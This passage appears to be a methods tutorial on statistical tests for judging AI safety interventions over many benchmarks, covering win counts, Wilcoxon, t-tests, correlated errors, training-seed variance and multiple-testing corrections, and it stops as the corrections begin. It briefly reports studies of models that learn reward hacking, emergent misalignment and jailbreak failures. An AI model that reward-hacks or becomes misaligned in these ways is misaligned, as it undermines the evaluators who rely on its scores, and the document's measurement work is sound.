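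Counting wins on five benchmarks can never give a two-sided p-value below 0.05, because even five wins out of five give 0.06. Larger suites can reach that threshold with a smaller share of wins, such as 9 out of 10, 15 out of 20, or 35 out of 53. The OpenAI intervention won 44 out of 53, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 6 in 10 million and a 95% confidence interval for the share of wins of about 71% to 91%. Both figures assume that the 53 evaluations are independent, which is doubtful because the suite has several tests of deception and several of health advice.

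Counting wins requires a rule for exact ties, and a team that chose the rule after seeing the scores could choose the one that gave the conclusion it wanted. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006), the standard reference on these tests in machine learning, compares two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. One version won on ten data sets, lost on two and tied on two. Demšar splits ties evenly, which makes 11 wins out of 14. His table of critical values treats that as significant at the 0.05 level, although the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. Dropping the ties leaves 10 wins out of 12 and a p-value of 0.039.

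### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The sign test treats a gain of 0.2 points the same as a gain of 20. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* partly accounts for size. Suppose five benchmarks have effects of +8, +5, −3, +2 and −1.

1. Rank the effects by size, ignoring their signs. The −1 gets rank 1, the +2 rank 2, the −3 rank 3, the +5 rank 4 and the +8 rank 5.
2. Add up the ranks of the gains (2 + 4 + 5 = 11) and of the losses (1 + 3 = 4).
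3. Compare the smaller sum with its distribution under the null hypothesis. If each rank is equally likely to belong to a gain or a loss, there are 32 possible patterns of signs. In seven of them the losses' ranks add up to 4 or less, so the one-sided p-value is 7/32, or 0.22, and the two-sided value is 0.44.

In the ten-effect example from the previous section, nine small gains take ranks 1 to 9, which add up to 45, and the loss of 25 points takes rank 10. The two-sided p-value is 0.084 for the Wilcoxon test and 0.021 for the sign test. So the sign test result is significant in favor of an intervention whose mean effect is −0.88, and the Wilcoxon result is fairly close to significant. The Wilcoxon test gives the loss more weight than any single gain, but that weight depends only on rank, so a loss of 3 points or 90 points would count the same.

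The rank sums can also be interpreted as counts of averages. If we average each of the ten effects with itself and with every other effect, counting each pair once, we get 55 averages. The 10 that involve the −25 are negative and the other 45 are positive, and these counts equal the rank sums. The test therefore examines whether the average of two randomly chosen effects is positive more often than negative.

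That is an unusual thing to want to know. It becomes a more familiar question if the effects have a symmetric distribution, so that effects a given distance above and below the center are equally common. The center is then both the mean and the median, and the test applies to both. Without symmetry, the test can reject the null hypothesis when the mean or the median is zero:

- An intervention gains about 1 point on 90% of tasks and loses 9 points on the other 10%. The true mean effect is zero. With 90 gains and 10 losses among 100 benchmarks, the Wilcoxon p-value is below one in a million.
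- An intervention has 20 small losses and 20 larger gains, with a median close to zero. The sign test gives a p-value of 1, the weakest possible evidence, while Wilcoxon gives about 0.007 because the gains take all the high ranks.

*Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, notes that a strict user would test for symmetry before running the Wilcoxon test. In practice, people skip this step, and it would not help much with a small suite, which has too little data to reveal most asymmetries.

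### Demšar's case against the t-test

Both tests compete with the *paired t-test*, which divides the mean effect by its estimated standard error:

t = mean / (s / √N),

where s is the standard deviation of the effects across benchmarks. The further t is from zero, the smaller the p-value. For the 13 OpenAI evaluations outside the trained traits, the mean is 6.1 points and s is 6.2, so t is about 3.5. Unlike the other two tests, this one comes with an interval for the mean, in this case from 2.4 to 9.9 points.

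The table compares the three tests on these 13 evaluations and on the ten-effect example, including two variants in which only the tenth effect changes. All p-values are two-sided.

| Effects | Mean | Sign test | Wilcoxon | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine small gains, one loss of 25 | −0.88 | 0.021 | 0.084 | 0.75 |
| Nine small gains, one loss of 3 | +1.32 | 0.021 | 0.084 | 0.03 |
| Nine small gains, one gain of 25 | +4.12 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
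| 13 OpenAI evaluations (12 wins) | +6.1 | 0.003 | 0.0007 | 0.004 |

On the OpenAI data, all three tests give strong evidence of a gain. Wilcoxon's p-value is the smallest because the only loss, 0.3 points, is the second-smallest effect. Measuring the effects in log odds would not change Wilcoxon's p-value, because the loss would keep its rank and the infinite effect on Emotional Reliance would take the highest rank, though it would make a mean useless. If the loss had been 30 points instead of 0.3, the sign test's p-value would have stayed at 0.003, Wilcoxon's would have risen to 0.02, and the t-test's to about 0.26.

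Demšar argues against the t-test for three reasons. It requires *commensurable* effects, so a point on one data set must mean as much as a point on another. With fewer than about 30 data sets, it also requires the effects to follow a bell curve, and a sample that small cannot show whether they do. Outliers also distort it. In the third row of the table, an extreme case, the intervention wins on all ten benchmarks, yet the t-test result is not significant. If the tenth gain had been 2.8 points instead of 25, the p-value would have been below 0.0001. The larger gain raises the mean, but it raises the standard error much more.

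The sign test avoids all three problems because it needs no common scale and ignores the size of outliers. However, Demšar considers it too weak for general use and recommends Wilcoxon as the compromise. In his C4.5 example with 14 data sets, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.057, while Wilcoxon gives about 0.009 because the two losses were small.

To see how the tests behave on real data, Demšar compared seven classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) on 40 data sets. For each pair of classifiers, he drew ten data sets at random, ran the tests and repeated this 1,000 times. He could also weight the draw toward data sets that favored one classifier, and his main table uses a strong weighting. In that table, the Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis more often than the t-test for all 21 pairs. Averaged over the pairs, the Wilcoxon test rejected it in 63% of the draws, the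 t-test in 36% and the sign test in 31%.

Demšar takes this as a sign that the t-test's assumptions fail on real data, since in theory it should be the most sensitive of the three tests when those assumptions hold. But these are rates of rejection, and nobody knows how many of the rejections were correct. He acknowledges that the tests examine different kinds of difference, so the correct answer depends partly on the test. A test that rejects more often may be better at detecting real effects, or it may produce more false alarms.

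Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, argues that the test produces false alarms. The paper is about search engine research, where researchers compare two systems over a set of search topics, and about a quarter of papers at the main conferences use Wilcoxon. Urbano blames textbooks, 18 of the 25 reviewed, for describing non-parametric tests (those, like Wilcoxon, that do not assume a bell curve) as making no assumptions at all. Wilcoxon does assume that the effects are distributed symmetrically, which Urbano considers a far stronger requirement than anything the t-test needs in practice. The t-test needs only the *mean* of the effects to follow a bell curve approximately, and by the central limit theorem it will, given enough observations. Other rank tests have similar problems. Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues (2022), in *The robusTest package*, simulated two quantities with no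 rank correlation, and the usual Spearman test gave a false positive in about 13% of samples instead of the intended 5%.

The invented intervention that gains 1 point on 90% of tasks and loses 9 on the rest shows how far each side is right. Its true mean effect is zero, so a test of the mean should reject in only 5% of suites. With random suites of 100 benchmarks, the t-test rejects in about 7% and Wilcoxon in nearly all of them, which is Urbano's point. With suites of ten, however, both reject in about 35%, because about that many suites include none of the tasks that the intervention harms. Every effect in those suites is a gain, so no test could detect the problem.

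Urbano's objection seems right for anyone who wants to know about the mean, as most people who report a mean effect do. Demšar's concern about outliers still matters in suites of ten or fifteen benchmarks, which are too small for the central limit theorem to help much. In safety training, the worrying pattern is many small gains with a few large losses, the kind of asymmetry that makes Wilcoxon results misleading. It makes sense to use the t-test for the mean and the sign test for the share of benchmarks that improve, and to plot the effects before trusting either. Wilcoxon is a reasonable addition when the plot looks roughly symmetric.

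### Comparing several interventions

Teams often test several versions of an intervention at once. The *Friedman test* extends the idea of ranking to this case, but it ranks models within each benchmark instead of ranking effects across benchmarks. The best of k models gets rank 1 and the worst gets rank k. If the models are equally good, their average ranks over N benchmarks should all be close to (k + 1)/2. The test measures how far they are from that value:

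χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)² / 4],

where ΣR² is the sum of the squared average ranks. With enough models and benchmarks, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

Demšar's example compares plain C4.5 with three tuned versions on 14 data sets. The average ranks are 3.14 for the plain version and 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96 for the tuned ones. The Friedman statistic is 9.28, with a p-value of about 0.03, so the four probably do not perform equally well.

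The Friedman test doesn't identify which models differ. For that, researchers use a follow-up, or *post-hoc*, test. The best known is the Nemenyi test, under which two models differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than a *critical difference*:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N),

where q depends on the number of models and allows for the number of pairs. In the example, the critical difference is 1.25 and the largest gap is 1.18, so Nemenyi finds no significant difference at all. But if the aim from the start was only to compare each tuned version with the plain one, there are three comparisons to allow for instead of six. A simple correction for three comparisons then finds one significant improvement, and a more efficient one, Holm's procedure, finds two. A safety team with one baseline and several interventions is usually in this position and should not pay for comparisons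 it does not need.

When every pair does matter, some procedures are better than Nemenyi's test. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, compared five classifiers on 30 data sets, which gives ten pairs. Nemenyi's test gave four significant differences, Holm's procedure gave five, and two more elaborate procedures gave six and eight. If classifiers A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both, so some combinations of null hypotheses are impossible. The two elaborate procedures correct only for the combinations that are possible.

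All of these procedures can share a more basic flaw, described in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015). A model's average rank depends on every other model in the comparison, so adding or removing C can change the verdict on A and B. In one of the paper's examples, A beats B by 30 points on ten data sets and loses by 30 points on ten others, and the sign test, Wilcoxon and the t-test all give a p-value of 1. Adding three other algorithms separates the average ranks of A and B by 1.5, more than the critical difference of 1.4, so the difference between them becomes significant even though their scores haven't changed.

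Adding models to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. In a simulation with 20 data sets, the sign test detected B's true advantage over A 94% of the time. With three much stronger algorithms added, the mean-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time. The three always ranked highest, so they didn't change the gap between A's and B's mean ranks, but they raised the threshold for significance. The mean-rank test was also inconsistent on real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of a classifier called naive Bayes on 54 data sets. The test found a significant difference in seven cases out of ten, depending on which two other classifiers were included. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 in every case.

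This could easily happen in a safety paper, because researchers often test a full intervention alongside weaker versions of it, each with one component removed. Suppose there are four weaker versions, and the full intervention beats the baseline on exactly half of 20 benchmarks. On the 10 benchmarks where the baseline wins, it ranks first and the full intervention second, a gap of one rank. On the other 10, the full intervention ranks first, the weaker versions come next, and the baseline ranks sixth, a gap of five. The full intervention is therefore two ranks ahead on average, which exceeds the critical difference of about 1.7. Its lead counts as significant only because the weaker versions were included in the ranking, since it and the baseline each won 10 benchmarks.

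Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of models with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test if the differences between their scores are plausibly symmetric, and with the sign test otherwise, then correcting for the number of pairs. The Friedman test still works as an overall check for any difference among the models. With only two models, it is the same as the sign test.

### Counting only significant wins

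Demšar argues against counting a win only if it is statistically significant on its own benchmark. Some researchers count this way because the other wins could be luck. In his survey of papers from a leading machine learning conference between 1999 and 2003, between 4% and 16% of the relevant papers each year did so. He imagines algorithm A beating algorithm B on all of 1,000 data sets, but never by a significant margin. A count of significant wins would be zero. Chance could explain any one of these wins, but if the algorithms were equally good, the sign test would put the probability of A winning all 1,000 at about 1 in 10^301.

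Less extreme cases are common. Suppose an intervention has a true effect of +2 points on each of 20 independent benchmarks, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. On average, about 17 of the 20 measured effects will be positive, and 17 positive effects give a one-sided p-value of 0.001 in a sign test. Only about three will be individually significant, so a report of "3 significant improvements out of 20" would make a consistent gain look like a failure.

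The number of significant wins also depends partly on how many large benchmarks the suite contains, because a 3-point gain may be significant on a benchmark with 5,000 items but not on one with 200.

In the OpenAI study, counting only the significant results makes little difference as long as the sign test leaves out the undecided ones. The 30 significant gains and 3 significant losses give a one-sided p-value of about 7 in 10 million, almost the same as for all 53 evaluations. Counting the 20 undecided results as failures gives 30 successes out of 53 and a p-value of about 0.2. Significance on individual benchmarks is still useful for finding where an effect lies. For example, it identifies three losses that deserve investigation and that the total of 44 wins doesn't show.

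### Why a win count cannot show size

The OpenAI intervention won on 14 of the 16 evaluations that use production data (88%) and on 30 of the other 37 (81%). However, its mean gain on the production-data evaluations was less than a third of its mean gain on the others. Anyone who judged by wins alone would conclude that the intervention works at least as well on real traffic as elsewhere.

A small p-value doesn't indicate a large effect either. An intervention that raised scores by a tenth of a point on each of 20 benchmarks would have a two-sided p-value of about 2 in a million on both the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, even though the benefit would be negligible.

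The count can even favor the worse model. *MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026) calls this problem "magnitude-blindness" and illustrates it with invented data. Method A scores 0.81 against B's 0.80 on 30 data sets, but 0.10 against 0.95 on ten others. A wins on 30 of the 40, and the sign test favors it with a two-sided p-value of 0.002, although its mean score is about 0.20 lower. The Wilcoxon test finds no significant difference, because A's ten large losses take the ten highest ranks and roughly balance its 30 small wins.

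To address this, Rajabinasab and colleagues multiply each method's rank by a weight that grows as its score approaches the worst score on that data set. This separates the methods in their examples, all of which include a third method. But the weights depend on the other methods in the pool, so the objection to mean ranks applies to them too. With two models, the formula gives the winner a score of 1 and the loser a score of 4, however large the gap, so it is another way of counting wins. For a single intervention and its baseline, the mean effect with its confidence interval and a list of the largest losses are simpler and more informative.

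## When benchmarks are related to one another

The sign test treats the results of 53 evaluations as independent, like 53 flips of a fair coin, but benchmark results can be strongly related. For example, several of the evaluations may come from the same authors, or an unlucky training run may have lowered the baseline's scores on all 53. Related benchmarks can carry less information than the same number of independent ones, and a test that ignores this gives p-values that are too small.

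### What benchmarks can share

Some benchmarks share items or sources. Jagadeesh and colleagues studied how 33 alignment evaluations relate to one another. Five of them come from a single paper on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. If that paper's style of question suits one of two models being compared, that model gets five lucky results instead of one.

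Benchmarks can also share a grader. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) averages ten measures of misalignment, all judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. If that judge is lenient toward a style of writing that one training method encourages, all ten scores will be biased toward that method.

Every benchmark in a suite is run on the same two trained models. Random variation in training can therefore shift many scores together, even if the benchmarks have different authors, items and graders.

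Finally, benchmarks that look quite different can measure the same underlying behavior. A test of deception in written reasoning and a test of cheating on coding tasks, for example, may both depend on a general tendency toward honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues include this in their hypothesis. Across OpenAI's models, the score for the traits they trained correlated at 0.84 with DeceptionBench, a public test of deception, and at 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy. If training makes a model more honest, the gains on all of these tests are real. But twenty such gains may come from one change in the model, and they would provide little evidence about tasks that depend on something other than honesty.

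### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Researchers usually measure how two benchmarks are related by scoring many models on both and calculating the correlation. Jagadeesh and colleagues did this with 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, and found a mean correlation of 0.107 between pairs of evaluations. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times, and 95% of the resulting means fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The evaluations are therefore related, but weakly on average.

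The team also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. This combination captured 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. When they left out each evaluation in turn and built the combination from the rest, it predicted the models' scores on the omitted evaluation with a mean correlation of 0.288. This is decent evidence that the evaluations partly measure something in common, at least among OpenAI's models.

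The sign test requires independent errors in the measured effects, and errors can be independent even when scores are correlated. Suppose an algebra test and a geometry test correlate at 0.95 across models because larger models do better on both. Now compare two models whose true abilities are equal. One may win on algebra because the questions happened to suit it, but the geometry questions are different, so the algebra result doesn't help us predict which model will win on geometry.

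An intervention can raise scores on two benchmarks together even when they are uncorrelated across models. For example, both may use a grader that gives longer answers higher scores. If the intervention makes a model write longer answers, its scores on both will rise without the model being any safer.

Much of the correlation between scores comes from general capability, which usually differs little between an intervention model and its baseline. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on 12 tests of spatial and robotic reasoning. The mean correlation between tests was 0.487, and it fell to 0.250 after controlling for general ability with images and text. In the OpenAI data, controlling for science, mathematics and coding ability lowered the mean from 0.107 to 0.063.

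Correlated scores matter indirectly, because they suggest how chance differences between training runs might affect several scores at once. If many evaluations depend on honesty, a run that happens to produce a slightly more honest model will raise its scores on all of them. To measure this directly, researchers would have to retrain the same model several times and see which scores move together, since they can't measure it by comparing thirteen models of different sizes and generations.

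### The design effect

Suppose a suite has N benchmarks. Each measured effect has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two benchmarks correlate at r. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Here there are N variances of σ², and N(N − 1)/2 pairs with a covariance of rσ² each, so the variance of the sum is Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

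(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)r].

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/N. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, a term from survey research. Dividing N by the design effect gives the *effective number of benchmarks*, the number of independent benchmarks that would give an equally precise mean.

Small correlations matter in large suites because there are so many pairs (53 benchmarks form 1,378). As N grows, the effective number of benchmarks approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand benchmarks are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. If the correlation varies from pair to pair, the formula still works with the average correlation, provided that all the errors have the same variance.

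If the errors in the 53 measured effects correlated at 0.107, the mean correlation that Jagadeesh and colleagues found for scores, the design effect would be 1 + 52 × 0.107, or about 6.6. The 53 evaluations would then estimate the mean effect only as precisely as about 8 independent ones.

The win count needs a separate calculation because it uses only the signs of the effects. If two errors follow bell curves around zero and correlate at r, they have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For r = 0.107 this is 53.4%, compared with 50% for independent errors, so the correlation between the signs is about 0.068. This gives the count a design effect of about 4.5 and an effective number of about 12.

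If the errors were independent, the 44 wins would be 4.8 standard deviations above the 26.5 expected by chance. Dividing by the square root of the design effect lowers the 4.8 to about 2.3. The one-sided p-value rises from less than one in a million to about one in a hundred.

| Assumed correlation of errors | Effective number for the mean | Effective number for the win count | Standard deviations above chance for 44 wins |
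|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 53 | 4.8 |
| 0.063 | 12 | 17 | 2.7 |
| 0.107 | 8 | 12 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 5 | 1.4 |

Nobody has published the correlation of the errors in the OpenAI study, so none of these rows is an estimate for it. But r is the share of the error variance that all the benchmarks have in common, so we can get some idea of which values are plausible. In the invented example from the first section, luck that moves all of a model's scores together had a standard deviation of 3 points, and a separate calculation used 4.4 points for luck that affects each benchmark separately. These figures give r = 9/(9 + 19.4), or about 0.32. Noise from test items would lower this somewhat, but 0.3 is not an extreme assumption. At that value, 44 wins out of 53 would no longer be significant.

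A t-test needs a correction as well, and the data give no warning of it. The test estimates the error of the mean from the spread of the effects, but a shared error moves every effect by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. The correction is to divide t by

√([1 + (N − 1)r] / (1 − r)).

For the 13 evaluations outside the trained traits, t was about 3.5, with a p-value of 0.004. If those evaluations are correlated with one another at r = 0.107, t falls to about 2.2 and the p-value rises to about 0.05.

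### Other ways to count benchmarks

The AI literature also contains other counts of how many benchmarks a suite "really" has, and it is easy to mistake them for the effective number above. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, proposed *effective dimensionality*, which they calculate from the variance along each principal component:

ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where λ is the variance along one component. If a single component has all the variance, ED is 1. If K components share it equally, ED is K. The six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models, have an ED of only 1.7. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

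For 53 benchmarks that all correlate at 0.107, ED is about 33, although the effective number for the mean is 8. One shared component has a variance of about 6.6, and the other 52 have about 0.9 each. Variation along those 52 components cancels out in the mean, because higher scores on some benchmarks offset lower scores on others, so all of the mean's error comes from the shared component. ED is higher because it also counts the 52 small components. It describes how many ways a suite can distinguish between models, which is useful when choosing benchmarks, but it is far too large to use as the sample size in a significance test.

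The two numbers are closer when correlations are strong. If the six leaderboard scores all correlated equally, an ED of 1.7 would imply a correlation of about 0.72 and an effective number of 1.3.

ED also depends on which models researchers include. For the six-score leaderboard, it ranged from about 1.5 to 2.2 across seven subgroups of models. Individual correlations can even change sign. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MuSR, correlated at −0.64 among 188 selected models but at about +0.50 among all 4,576. This is another reason to be cautious about a figure from 13 models made by one company.

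Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, used a threshold instead. They ran eight models, each with two different sets of agent software, on 54 benchmarks. They then selected benchmarks one at a time until every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with a selected one, which took 12 benchmarks. Someone who wants a rough ranking of models could therefore save a lot of money by running only those 12.

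The other 42 benchmarks may still add information when testing an intervention. Two benchmarks that correlate at 0.7 share only about half their variance, so an intervention could easily improve results on one and worsen them on the other. The number of benchmarks kept, 12, also depends on the threshold, and a stricter one would have kept more.

### One training run per model

As the first section showed, adding benchmarks doesn't average out luck that affects all of a model's scores. If each model was trained only once, the scores reflect only the sum of that luck and the intervention's true effect, and no analysis can separate the two. It is like a drug trial with one patient on the drug, one on a placebo and 53 blood tests for each. The tests may prove that the patients differ, but they can't show that the drug is the reason.

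How serious this is depends on how much runs vary, which several recent studies have measured. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest, with 150 models of about a billion parameters. The researchers pretrained three models on each of 25 data recipes, then gave each model the same safety training twice with different seeds. They measured how often each resulting model failed to refuse harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks. The data recipe explained 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run 32% and the safety-training seed 19%. These shares are rough (the interval for the seed runs from 11% to 37%), but random differences between pretraining runs and between safety-training seeds together account for about half the variance.

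On individual prompts, however, changing the pretraining run had a larger effect than changing only the safety-training seed. Two models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the safety-training seed failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 with a new pretraining run on the same data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates remained the most effective in 67% of pairs when only the safety-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining run changed.

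The two OpenAI models started from the same point, so neither benefited from a luckier pretraining run. However, the result may not hold for other starting points. The 19% figure may also be too low for reinforcement learning (RL). The seeds in this experiment changed only the order of the training examples, whereas in RL a model generates its own training data, so small early differences can grow.

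A single run can mislead. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested whether training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment, using 12 open models and two seeds. The effect was significant with both seeds for two models and with only one seed for three. For Qwen3-30B-Base, the effect was 0.34 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 1.00 with the other. A significant result with one seed and a non-significant result with the other doesn't prove that the seeds truly differed, but a team that ran only one seed would have reached different conclusions about those three models depending on which seed it used.

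Sometimes a method works in most runs and fails in a few. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compared ways to stop misbehavior from spreading beyond the task on which a model learned it. Only one set of training documents succeeded with every seed. *Inoculation prompting*, in which researchers tell the model during training that the bad behavior is acceptable there, also failed with at least one seed. A single run would probably have made some of the methods that failed look reliable.

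Repeated runs can also rule out a claim that one method is better than another. *DACE* compares two safety-training methods that differed clearly in resistance to jailbreaks, but it treats any ordering of them on harmless requests and instruction-following as noise.

Most safety studies still train each model once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of models and training data with one seed each, and acknowledges that its error bars leave out variation between runs. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) repeats only the final fine-tuning stage, and only for some of its models. This takes less compute than full retraining, but it measures random variation from that stage only.

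### Repeating the training

The direct remedy is to train several models with the intervention and several without it, then treat each run as one observation. Jose and Stastny did this when they tested a method that backfired. They trained models on invented documents that present reward hacking as acceptable, hoping this would keep the models from becoming misaligned in other ways if they later learned to cheat on coding tasks. After learning to cheat, the four models trained on the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five trained without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

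There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four. If the documents made no difference, the probability of that division would be 1/126, or 0.008. This calculation is a *permutation test*, and it doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. The models trained on the documents also scored higher on all ten measures of misalignment. A sign test on the ten measures would give a one-sided p-value of 0.001, but it would treat the measures as independent even though they all come from the same nine runs.

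A permutation test also shows how limited the evidence from a few runs is. The table gives the smallest possible p-value, which occurs when every run with the intervention beats every run without it.

| Runs per group | Ways to divide them | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
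| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

A t-test on the runs can reach smaller p-values with fewer runs, but it assumes that their results follow a bell curve. That is a poor assumption for a method that usually works and occasionally fails completely.

Both the intervention and the baseline need repeated runs. With five intervention runs and only one baseline run, chance variation in the baseline run would affect every comparison. Extra runs don't correct a biased grader, which will make the same mistake every time, so researchers also need a second grader or human labels. Chang and colleagues measured how much more alike two models are when they share a pretraining run, and labeled 1,200 responses themselves to check their automated judge. On these responses, the difference in correlation was 0.203 with the judge's labels and 0.156 with the human labels. The finding held with human labels, though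 the judge may have inflated the difference.

### Comparing a baseline with itself

An option that needs less compute is to train one extra baseline with a new seed and compare it with the original on the whole suite. Only the seed has changed, so the true effect is zero and any difference must be noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose experiments in Greek appeared in the first section, describe this as the control condition for every other comparison and liken it to measuring the same object twice to find out how precise a ruler is.

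This *null test* can give strong evidence that errors are related, but weaker evidence that they are independent. If the errors were independent, two baselines would each win between 20 and 33 of the 53 benchmarks about 95% of the time. If one baseline won 40, the errors would almost certainly be related, and the intervention's 44 wins would look much less impressive. But even if the errors correlated at 0.3, each baseline would still win between 20 and 33 about 40% of the time.

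A single null test also gives a very poor estimate of how much scores differ by luck. If the mean scores of two baselines differ by 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of such differences runs from about 0.9 to 64 points. More baselines narrow this interval quickly, but they don't measure variation among the intervention models, which may be larger.

Null tests that don't involve retraining measure fewer sources of noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared two independent sets of answers from the same model and found no difference, as expected. This confirms that noise from answers and grading doesn't create false effects, but the test can't show whether a second training run would have produced the same model.

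In the OpenAI study, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model with an ordinary helpfulness reward and compared it with the baseline on ten evaluations. This comparison is the closest thing in the study to a null test. Counting the model's wins over the baseline on all 53 evaluations would be more informative, because it would show how far the scores can move together without the intervention.

### Treating groups of benchmarks as units

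When benchmarks share items or sources, researchers can put the related ones into groups and treat each group as a single observation. Suppose a suite has 12 benchmarks in four groups:

| Group | Effects (points) | Group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | +10, +11, +12 | +11 |
| Reward hacking | +8, +9, +10 | +9 |
| Health advice | +1, +2, +3 | +2 |
| Sycophancy | −3, −2, −1 | −2 |

The overall mean is +5 points. A t-test on the 12 effects gives a standard error of 1.6 and a p-value of 0.01. But the benchmarks in each group are nearly duplicates, so the 12 effects amount to roughly four independent measurements. A t-test on the four group means gives a standard error of 3.0 and a p-value of 0.20.

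Researchers can also resample whole groups. They draw four groups at random, allowing repeats, keep every benchmark in each group, calculate the mean, and do this thousands of times. The standard deviation of those means estimates the standard error. *Cluster-robust* standard errors give the same result with a formula. To calculate them, researchers add up each group's deviations from the overall mean, square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of benchmarks. In this example both methods give 2.6, which is too small because they need many groups to be accurate. With only four groups, the t-test on group means is safer.

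The same methods work for related questions within one benchmark, where there are usually plenty of groups. Miller applied the formula to MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The standard error rose by a factor of 1.9, which, from the design effect, implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. For DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose by a factor of 3. Kaplan uses six paraphrases of each question and resamples whole questions because the paraphrases are related.

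Deciding which benchmarks belong together is harder, since their labels don't reliably show which ones are related. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of how well models use software tools, has 20 categories, but Sha and Zhao found that they form only seven groups. In the OpenAI data, two tests of sycophancy were strongly correlated, but two tests of reward hacking were not. The safest approach is probably to group benchmarks by documented origin, such as shared authors, items or graders, and to fix the groups before seeing the results. Grouping can't help with an error that affects every group, such as a lucky training run, because these methods assume that the groups are independent.

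### Giving near-duplicates less weight

Sorting benchmarks into groups with sharp boundaries doesn't capture partial overlap. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, account for it with *density weights*. They use a language model to convert each benchmark's description into a list of numbers, then calculate a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair. A benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all benchmarks, including itself. A benchmark with no close neighbors has a weight of 1, while three identical benchmarks have a weight of 1/3 each. If three copies of a deception test show a gain of 9 points and a health test shows a gain of 1, the plain mean is 7 and the weighted mean is 5.

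To test the method, they added copies of existing benchmarks to a collection of 148 and measured how far models moved in the ranking. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with density weights. Duplicates can shift rankings considerably. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged two pairs of near-duplicates in their suite of 12 benchmarks, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places.

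The main benefit of density weights is that they stop a team from giving one subject more influence, deliberately or not, by adding more tests of it. They did not noticeably improve how well the rankings predicted results on benchmarks left out of the analysis.

Weighting benchmarks by their descriptions can misjudge how their errors are related. Two benchmarks with similar descriptions may have independent errors, and two with very different descriptions may share a grader. Lin and Lin acknowledge this by assessing dependence between measurements separately. The weights change only the average and don't provide a standard error, so an analyst still needs one of the methods above to judge whether the average could be due to chance. Weighting also can't remove the effect of luck in training that raises every score by 4 points, because every weighted average rises by 4 points too.

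## Testing each benchmark and correcting for many tests

A test of the whole suite, such as a t-test on the mean effect, does not show which benchmarks improved and which got worse. To find out, researchers have to test each benchmark separately, and running many tests will produce some false positives.

### Why 53 tests produce false positives

When the true effect is zero, a test at the 5% level still gives a significant result 5% of the time. If an intervention did nothing, 53 tests would give an average of 2.65 significant results (53 × 0.05), about half of them apparent gains. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95^53, or 93%, so a team could nearly always find one to report even though its intervention had no effect. If the errors are positively correlated, the average is still 2.65, but the false positives cluster, so many suites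 would have none and a few would have many.

Researchers need to correct for multiple tests when they make claims about particular benchmarks, such as "the intervention reduced deception" or "three evaluations got worse". They don't need to correct a single test of a summary they chose in advance. For example, a t-test on the mean of 53 effects is one test. But an analyst who tries the t-test, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test and reports the smallest p-value has run three tests.

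### Four corrections on the same ten p-values

Suppose ten benchmarks have the p-values in the table below, seven of which are under 0.05. Each of the four standard corrections sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with its own list of cutoffs.

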